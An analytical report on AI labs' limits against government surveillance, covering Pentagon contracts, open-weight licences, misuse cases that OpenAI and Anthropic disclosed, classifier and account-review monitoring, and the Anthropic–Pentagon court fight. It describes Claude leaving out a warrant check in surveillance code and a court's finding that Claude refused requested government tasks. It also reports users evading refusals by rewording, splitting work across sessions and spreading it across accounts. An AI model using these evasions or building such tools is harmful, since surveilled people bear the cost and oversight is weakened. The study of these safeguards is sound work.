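Anthropic broke none of its published limits by making Claude Gov. Those limits concern what customers do, and the usage policy for this work openly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A company that had promised not to design surveillance tools would have found it harder to show that it had kept its word. Anthropic improved the model's grasp of dialects for customers that include intelligence agencies, which need that skill to follow intercepted calls. Hospitals and newsrooms can't buy Claude Gov, which weakens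 the usual defence that they need the same skill.

Other labs have made similar arrangements. In June 2025, OpenAI announced a government programme that would offer custom models for national security, according to The Washington Times. By that summer, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes language shared by all four contracts about "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis. The Pentagon could give the labs test data based on its own tasks and brief them on its missions. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also provides for company engineers to help military staff use the system, at combatant commands if necessary.

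Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted language doesn't go quite that far. It mentions intelligence analysis, which includes a lot of work that isn't surveillance, and the government blacked out much of the rest. But the test data weakens any lab's claim that it only makes general tools, because a lab that adjusts its model until the scores improve on an intelligence agency's own tasks has helped to design an intelligence product.

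### "Minimal refusal rates"

One of the contract documents suggests that the Pentagon also wanted fewer refusals. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon hoped the models would stop refusing.

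OpenAI says it never agreed to this language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. That denial is narrower because it does not cover earlier versions that have since been replaced.

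The evidence conflicts on whether this document is the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on February 6, 2026, to an expanded contract with the same version number, but it does not show that the text was the same. Neither side had released the correct version when The Intercept published its report.

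OpenAI's account is plausible, because lawyers often exchange drafts and records offices sometimes send out the wrong file. But outsiders have to take it on trust until the signed text appears. The evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models is much stronger, since OpenAI's denial depends on that being true.

The argument over the phrase has also drawn attention away from the heading above it, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The same heading appears in the agreement for classified networks that OpenAI signed on February 27, where all the text beneath it is blacked out. OpenAI therefore seems to have agreed to refine models for national security work, which matters more for a design promise than whatever it agreed about refusals.

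A model that rarely refuses may still have safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". But a lab can also reduce refusals by correcting mistaken ones, such as a refusal to translate a captured manual, or by relying more on its safety stack, the classifiers and monitoring it runs around the model. OpenAI said on February 28 that it controlled this stack and was not supplying models with "guardrails off". It added that other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name them, though the description partly fits what the court found about Claude Gov.

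### Licences for open weights

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up the safety stack, because whoever downloads them decides what software to run around the model. Other companies can also host and modify the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), so a customer without a data centre can rent it from a host the lab has never dealt with. The lab's remaining control is a licence, a set of conditions that users accept when they download the weights.

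Besides the privacy rule in Llama 3's policy, Meta's licence terms prohibit "espionage" and military uses, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). A contractor with a legal department may well obey such terms, and Meta could sue a company it caught breaking them. But Meta has no way to detect violations by anyone who runs the model privately.

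Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, used Klyman's collection of policies to compare open and closed developers. Open developers averaged fewer rules on misinformation (2.69 against 3.41) and on malicious or illegal activities (4.46 against 5.23). Neumann and Jones suggest that this is partly because such rules are hard to enforce once a model is public. But open developers had twice as many rules on sensitive and high-risk uses, including threats to national security (2.23 against 1.11), even though an army running a model on its own computers is about the hardest user to police. Perhaps a company still benefits from a rule it can't enforce, because it can say afterwards that it never approved the use.

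### How breaches come to light

In 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's main research academy, had fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to make "ChatBIT", a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized". A separate Chinese paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. This is closer to domestic surveillance than ChatBIT is, though Pomfret and Pang give few details.

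It isn't clear how good ChatBIT was or whether anybody deployed it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that it achieved much, because its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogues, "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in a model's original training. The small dataset is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT gained much new knowledge, but the fine-tuning could still have been useful, since OpenAI sees improvements from as few as 50 examples. The original training, which Meta had paid for, had already supplied the general skills.

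Meta's rules played no part in exposing either project. The researchers had described their work in academic papers.

In early 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a social-media monitoring tool. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in the West to Chinese security services in real time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*. One operator also had ChatGPT debug code for the tool. That code most often named Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, running through Ollama, a program that lets people use models on their own machines. OpenAI writes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it couldn't see whether or where anyone had deployed the code.

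OpenAI noticed the tool only because its operators used ChatGPT for paperwork and debugging, while another company's model apparently did the monitoring. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that such users sometimes "give us a glimpse" of what they do elsewhere. If the operators had also debugged the code with an open model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find.

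A case from 2026 is similar but less well documented. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sides with Chinese dissidents abroad, says that OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about a campaign against dissidents. The reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, as aids for writing content and monitoring targets, and put the number of operators in one province at 300. People exaggerate in work reports, so that figure may be too high.

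All these cases became known because someone published a paper or also used a closed model. Users who did neither would be missing from the short list of known cases, so the list is a very poor guide to how common the practice is.

### The gap between open and closed models

If a lab keeps its weights private and refuses to sell to an agency, how much this holds the agency back depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was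 177 days behind.

Three months may understate how far behind open models are. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally. Raschka also notes that labs may have had equally good models privately before releasing them.

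Running the best open model takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes of memory, which is out of reach for a stalker with a laptop but not for an intelligence agency. Llama 3.1 8B would need only about eight gigabytes at the same size per weight, and the operators of the protest-monitoring tool apparently thought it was good enough.

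Even a ten-month gap therefore matters little for most surveillance work. The indexes measure performance on demanding tests, but the agency needs a model to summarise and label a million phone calls, which is repetitive work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, expects them to take a growing share of such work. The gap matters more for harder jobs, such as working out who wrote an anonymous post, but not for very long. Lermen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check their matches. No publicly available closed model reached Kimi's score before September 2026, so by Raschka's measure anyone can now download a model stronger than GPT-5.2.

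A lab can still cost the agency some money by withholding its newest model. Suppose the new model would have halved the agency's false alarms, saving the $5,500 a day estimated earlier. If an open model catches up after 93 days, the lab's refusal will have cost the agency about $510,000, which it can easily afford. (Whether the lab should refuse anyway is a separate question.) During those three months, the agency's older model would also wrongly flag about 5,000 more calls a day than the new one, so the refusal would also harm people whose calls the agency is reading.

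## Can refusals and monitoring stop a prohibited use?

Refusals and monitoring stop some blatant requests. They have also exposed several government surveillance projects, though usually after the model had done much of the work. A lab can monitor a model only where it can see the model's traffic, so a lab that has published its weights or put a model on a classified network must rely almost entirely on the refusals it trained into the model.

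### What each safeguard can see

A refusal happens inside the conversation. The model judges the request from what the user has typed, plus any files and standing instructions, and can decline before doing any of the work.

A classifier is separate from the model but reads much the same text. Anthropic uses classifiers to check both what users type and what Claude answers, before or after the answer reaches the user. A lab can update a classifier without retraining the model. It can also have the classifier flag a request silently, whereas a refusal encourages the user to try another wording. But a classifier can't distinguish a phone company's transcript from an intelligence agency's.

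In account review, analysts study what an account has done over weeks or months, which other accounts seem connected to it, and what is publicly known about the people behind it. OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

Suppose a user asks on Monday for code that reads a phone company's call records. On Tuesday they ask for a program that finds phones that are often in the same place, and on Thursday for a web page that takes a phone number and shows a summary of its owner's activity. A telecoms engineer might need any of these for billing, network planning or customer support. If each request starts a new conversation, the model has no record of the earlier ones, and a classifier that scores them separately will probably pass all three. Only a review of the whole week's requests would show that the user is building a system for watching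 people.

### A national wiretap, built by one subscriber

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption.

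The platform also writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant asked Claude to leave the warrant check out of the dossier component, and Claude's code omitted it. The platform runs on the agency's own computers and uses a local language model, not Claude, to write the dossiers. The agency therefore still had its system after Anthropic banned the account, though the consultant could no longer use Claude for engineering work.

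Anthropic describes Claude as the "primary engineering workforce" for Lakana 360, although no Anthropic engineer worked on the project and the company had never promised not to design surveillance tools. A company that does make that promise now has to say whether it covers code its model writes for customers. If it doesn't, the promise leaves out a large and growing share of software development.

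### What the models refused

In the other cases, the models tended to refuse the worst requests and help with the rest. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, was trying to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units. Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas in bulk. But it drew up profiles of people who might be open to an approach because of money trouble or separation from their families, and it translated their replies while the user, who spoke no Arabic, chatted with them.

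Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iran's security agencies, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. One product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

Some refusals didn't last. Claude declined a user's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The user tried again with different prompts and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included intercepting petitioners and summoning people for coercive talks.

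OpenAI's models have also given partial help. Users who appeared to have links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send out risk alerts. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. This was a sensible compromise, though storage advice is useful to someone who already has the data.

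Anthropic gives something close to a refusal rate for one Iranian user, who was building spyware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user broke the work into small web-development tasks across separate sessions. Even at a 90% refusal rate, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent, but a persistent user also learns from each refusal.

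That figure comes from one investigation into one user, and it concerns malware more than reading and sorting other people's messages. The surveillance cases also involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which may behave differently. A controlled test would give a model the same surveillance job stated openly, disguised, and split into pieces. It would also include innocent requests with nearly the same wording, to count mistaken refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests how well models can do jobs such as finding people from fragments of information, not whether they refuse. On some military and intelligence tasks, models could do work that previously required scarce human experts. Each missed refusal does more harm as models get better at this work.

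### How users gave themselves away

The protest-monitoring tool that OpenAI exposed in February 2025 was the first AI surveillance tool of its kind the company had found, according to *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025). More cases followed. The table draws on OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) and *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), and on the 2026 reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. The second column lists clues to who the users were, because the companies rarely say what first drew their attention.

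| Case | Clues | What the model had done | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest-monitoring tool (OpenAI, February 2025) | Prompts in Chinese during mainland working hours; claims that reports went to embassies and intelligence agents | Edited sales material and debugged code | OpenAI banned the accounts but couldn't tell whether anyone was running the tool |
| Warning system for travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people (OpenAI, October 2025) | A plan to compare transport bookings with police records | Helped with a general proposal | OpenAI banned the user but couldn't confirm whether the system existed |
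| Opinion-monitoring system (OpenAI, June 2026) | Police jargon; questions about protests and crowd movements in Shanghai | Gave general advice on data storage | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| Commercial platform profiling people in Iran and the Gulf (Anthropic, 2026) | A close match with a surveillance company's leaked brochure | Sorted posts, about 25 at a time, by the writer's location, social group and politics | Anthropic banned the account during the pilot stage |
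| Chinese police and state security work (Anthropic, 2026) | Instructions to act as an analyst for the state; a VPN connection shared by two of the three operations | Wrote daily briefings and helped run a monitoring system | Anthropic banned the accounts and began tracking the users' habits |
| Iranian case-management system (Anthropic, 2026) | The system's own source code; tasks from senior officials | Built an interface for it and several tools for identifying people | Anthropic banned 16 accounts, after the Firefox extension had gone into use |

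Many of these users largely disclosed what they were doing. One told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government, and another mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. They had a practical reason to be open, because a model writes a better government briefing if the user says who will read it. A user who hides the purpose may get worse results, though probably not much worse for sorting posts or translating calls.

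Location was another sign of prohibited use. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so users there break the rules just by logging in, often through VPNs. A police force in a country where the labs sell openly wouldn't stand out this way.

The labs' reports may not represent surveillance in general, because they include only cases the labs detected, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel of those. The published cases mostly involve China and Iran, along with Mali and a company that may be Israeli-Singaporean. Those governments may well be the heaviest users, but the labs may also look hardest at them, or find them easiest to spot. OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot", and the subjects vary between reports. Its October 2026 report, for instance, concerned Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says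 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Nobody can calculate from such reports what share of surveillance the labs catch.

### After a refusal or a ban

A propaganda case suggests that a determined user can carry on after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish reports on dissidents also asked it, in mid-October 2025, to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found one of the report's hashtags on several websites, beside memes that hardly anyone had looked at and that didn't appear to come from its models.

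OpenAI learned that the refusal had failed to stop the campaign only because the user came back. If it had banned the user in mid-October, it would have denied them help with editing but could no longer have watched the operation. But a lab that keeps a suspicious account open to learn more risks helping with the next job. An early ban seems clearly better in a case like Mali's, because each week of help adds to a system that the lab can't later switch off.

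Bans have some value even when the user can go elsewhere. The commercial platform in the table was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the company had used the later stages of its system on real targets. Labs also pass on what they learn. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about a suspected propaganda operation in Kenya, and Anthropic found the account on its own service. But a banned user can often open another account, and one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

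### A hundred sessions in ten million

Surveillance is presumably a tiny fraction of what people do with a general-purpose model, so a lab looking for it has the same trouble with false alarms as the agency searching its million calls. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose a lab handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are surveillance. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

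- correct flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- share of flags that are right: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

If the lab banned everyone the classifier flagged, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes. If analysts instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the lab would need about 210 analysts working eight-hour days to find 90 sessions. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only nine sessions in a million, a rate about 110 times lower.

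Counting flags by account leaves far fewer cases to review. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 200,000 accounts with 50 sessions each, and two of those accounts do all the surveillance. Each of the two would collect about 45 flags. An innocent account would average one flag every 20 days, and if the errors were random, only about four innocent accounts would get three or more flags on the same day. If the lab reviewed only accounts with at least three flags in a day, it would check about six accounts instead of 10,090 sessions, and two of those accounts would be the ones doing surveillance.

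Real errors aren't random, because a divorce lawyer, a war-crimes researcher or a bank's fraud team would set off the classifier day after day for the same reasons. A spy can also spread the work across accounts. With 16 accounts, each would still get five or six flags, but with 100 accounts and one session in each, none would reach three flags unless the lab could link them.

The 90% catch rate is also optimistic. It might be realistic for requests to rank citizens by disloyalty, but a classifier that caught 90% of an agency's requests to summarise phone calls would also catch about 90% of a phone company's, because the two look alike. Anthropic admits that in one of its Chinese cases, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

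Labs ban accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of any of its policies or terms. Studying each account for an hour would have taken about 1,450 people working full time for those six months. Most of the bans presumably came from much quicker checks, and only a few cases get the painstaking investigations described in the threat reports.

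### Watching the customers

Account review works because analysts can read what customers write. To describe the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI's investigators compared a plan one person had typed in mid-October with a report the same person pasted in two weeks later. They also read that person's notes on dissidents, including an account of the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. A lab that can read a police officer's account this way can also read a union organiser's or a reporter's, and it has to look at many innocent people's accounts to find prohibited uses.

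Customers consent to monitoring when they accept a lab's terms. This consent is thin, like a bank customer's consent to fraud monitoring, and it doesn't cover the people whose messages customers paste in. Monitoring also creates records that a government can demand. A list of accounts that often discuss protests or police files would include activists as well as the officers who spy on them. Deleting conversations quickly reduces this danger, but then the lab's analysts can't reconstruct a project that took six months.

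Anthropic has tried to ease the conflict with a method called Clio, which its researchers described in a paper in December 2024. Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
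4. Clio drops groups that are too small and arranges the rest so that analysts can browse from broad topics to narrow ones.

Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In the researchers' main example, a network of accounts was using similar prompts to write spam to push websites up search rankings. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern broke its rules, although none of the conversations did on its own. Anthropic has since said that bulk analysis of conversations, together with classifiers, helped it find and ban other users, including one who ran more than a hundred social media bots for paying clients.

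For surveillance, though, Clio's privacy protections remove some of the evidence. Clio drops small groups to protect people whose conversations are unusual, as the Malian consultant's probably were. It also leaves out names and personal details to protect the people in a transcript, but an analyst may need those details to tell a complaint to a phone company from an intercepted call between friends. An agency that sent in a million calls a day would certainly form a group large enough for Clio to keep, but its title might be "summarise phone calls and mark urgent ones", which would be accurate and look like call-centre work. Somebody at the lab would have to trace the group back to an account and read its conversations to find out more.

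## Can a lab hold a government customer to its limits?

A lab can close the account of an ordinary customer it catches spying on people, but it has far less power over a government. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic kept both limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon bought from Anthropic's rivals and tried to punish the company. Two courts have since ruled on the punishment, but neither decided whether a lab could enforce limits that the Pentagon had accepted.

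### How the agreement broke down

Anthropic's limits caused no trouble at first. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the usage policy for Pentagon work always contained both limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of four such deals with leading labs.

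The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to all his department's contracts for AI services, which now had to allow "any lawful use".

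Over the winter, Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said Claude wasn't safe for either use. If the military used it to watch Americans, for instance, Claude might collect more about them than the user intended. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The second threat was hard to reconcile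 with the first, because it treated a supposed security risk as essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, and the government acted within a day:

- On February 27, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business that had nothing to do with the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.
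- On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws: section 3252, which covers purchases for national security systems, and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.
- On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

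### Who decides that a use breaks the limit?

Suppose an officer buys phone-location data and asks a model to name everyone who regularly visits a certain mosque in Ohio. The Pentagon's lawyers have approved the purchase. A lab's options for responding to this search depend on its contract.

Anthropic could have done very little under its old terms. The officer could have argued that watching one mosque isn't "mass" surveillance. Anthropic had written the limit and would surely have wanted a say in what it meant, but it wouldn't have known about the search. If it had somehow found out, it could have complained to the contractor running the platform or declined to supply the next version of Claude, but it couldn't have stopped the officer.

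OpenAI has more ways to object. The clause it added in March covers the deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, which describes this search fairly well. OpenAI also says it runs the model in the cloud, with its own safety stack, and doesn't install it on military devices in the field. It can update the classifiers, and it says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

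OpenAI might therefore notice the search, block it, complain and then end the contract. But the Pentagon's lawyers could say the search was permitted, and the published excerpts name nobody to settle the dispute. OpenAI's stated right to terminate depends on a breach. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", so it could reply that OpenAI had broken the contract by blocking a lawful search. A researcher with clearance who disagreed couldn't legally show classified evidence to a newspaper, or even to a colleague without clearance.

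Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was hardly neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business while OpenAI was gaining it. OpenAI does seem to have controls that Anthropic never had, but outsiders can't tell how well they would work in a real dispute.

According to press reports, Google's contract gives the company no veto, so the Pentagon decides. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If a filter blocked the officer's search, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen it.

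Much less is public about xAI's terms. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Under Hegseth's January policy, any new contract for that work should allow any lawful use. His remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns also suggests that xAI asked for few limits.

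| Lab | Who decides that a use breaks the limit | What the lab can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under its old terms | Unclear; only the military and its contractors could see the use | Complain, or withhold the next model |
| OpenAI | OpenAI can form its own view, but the published excerpts name no arbiter | Block the use through its safety stack; terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms |
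| Google, as reported | The Pentagon, for anything lawful | Object, but help adjust filters if asked |
| xAI | Probably the Pentagon | Not public |

The Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic was that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic had no way to do that, but OpenAI plausibly does, because under its terms it controls the filters on a live service. Since the Pentagon still chose OpenAI as the replacement, it probably cared less about a supplier's technical ability to interfere than about whether the supplier claimed a right to refuse lawful work.

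### The case against a supplier's veto

A serious democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the surveillance laws and judges interpret them, but nobody elected Amodei. If the law on purchased data is too loose, Congress can tighten it for every agency and supplier. A contract clause limits the use of only one company's product, and the company can drop the clause when its owners or finances change.

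The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier that makes itself part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This objection doesn't depend on disliking Anthropic's values. If Anthropic can refuse surveillance work, other suppliers would gain the same kind of veto, and one could use it to keep the military from defending an ally because it had customers on the other side.

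Another, practical argument is that soldiers need to know in advance whether a tool will work. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Vague limits add to the uncertainty because a commander can't be sure how the company will interpret "mass surveillance", and it would be absurd to call the company for an exception in the middle of an operation.

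The Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a military operation made this worry concrete. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Even so, an officer could reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't ask questions about operations.

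Anthropic replied that it had never tried to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company claimed a seller's right to say in advance what its product was for, in a contract the buyer was free to reject. It also argued that it knew Claude's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did.

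Claude's unreliability is a much better argument for limits on weapons than for limits on surveillance. Models are already good enough to be useful to a spy agency, so a surveillance limit based only on unreliability would lose its justification fairly soon. Anthropic's better argument for limiting surveillance is that the law has fallen behind AI.

The Pentagon can answer that Anthropic should take this up with Congress. Democratic accountability is the Pentagon's best argument in general, but it is weaker for secret surveillance than for most other things the military does, because it depends on Congress and the public being able to see what the agencies are doing. In a secret programme, "lawful" initially means whatever the government's own lawyers have approved, and voters can't punish officials for a programme they have never heard of. The bulk collection that Edward Snowden revealed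 had gone on this way for years.

The Pentagon had a good case for rejecting Anthropic's terms. It had a much weaker case for punishing the company, which had volunteered to help with the move to another supplier. The two sides could have ended their business relationship in the usual way, and the lawsuits are mostly about why they didn't.

### Judge Lin's rulings

District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers lawfully.

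Lin's final judgment on August 27 gave Anthropic nearly everything it had asked for, mainly on the ground that the government had retaliated against the company. The First Amendment generally forbids the government from punishing a company for speaking on public matters, and Lin held that a public argument about contract terms can count as such speech. She found evidence of a retaliatory motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo supporting the designation said the company had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

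The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also pointed out that Michael sent an optimistic email on March 4, two days after the date on his memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

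Lin's other findings concerned the procedure and the law:

- The government gave Anthropic no chance to answer before acting. Michael's central fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which the company could easily have corrected.
- Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, and Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly.
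- Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded this.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority to give the order.

After dropping its claim about a remote shutdown, the government argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of Claude. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). Testing may well miss a carefully hidden flaw. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than other labs' models, so this risk can't be why it singled out Anthropic.

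### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their decision depended heavily on two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*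 (2026). On that reading, a lab that trains its model to refuse certain work can be a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good.

Anthropic's lack of a kill switch didn't persuade the majority, which said that the company shapes each new version of its model through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority saw no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions on AI regulation. It also treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless, since Anthropic later received the supporting documents and asked Hegseth to reconsider, without success.

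Katsas also gave weight to the Pentagon's practical argument that AI models with too many constraints could shut down and cause operations to fail. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this a "deeply sobering prospect." In the majority's view, the president and the secretary had to balance that danger against the others.

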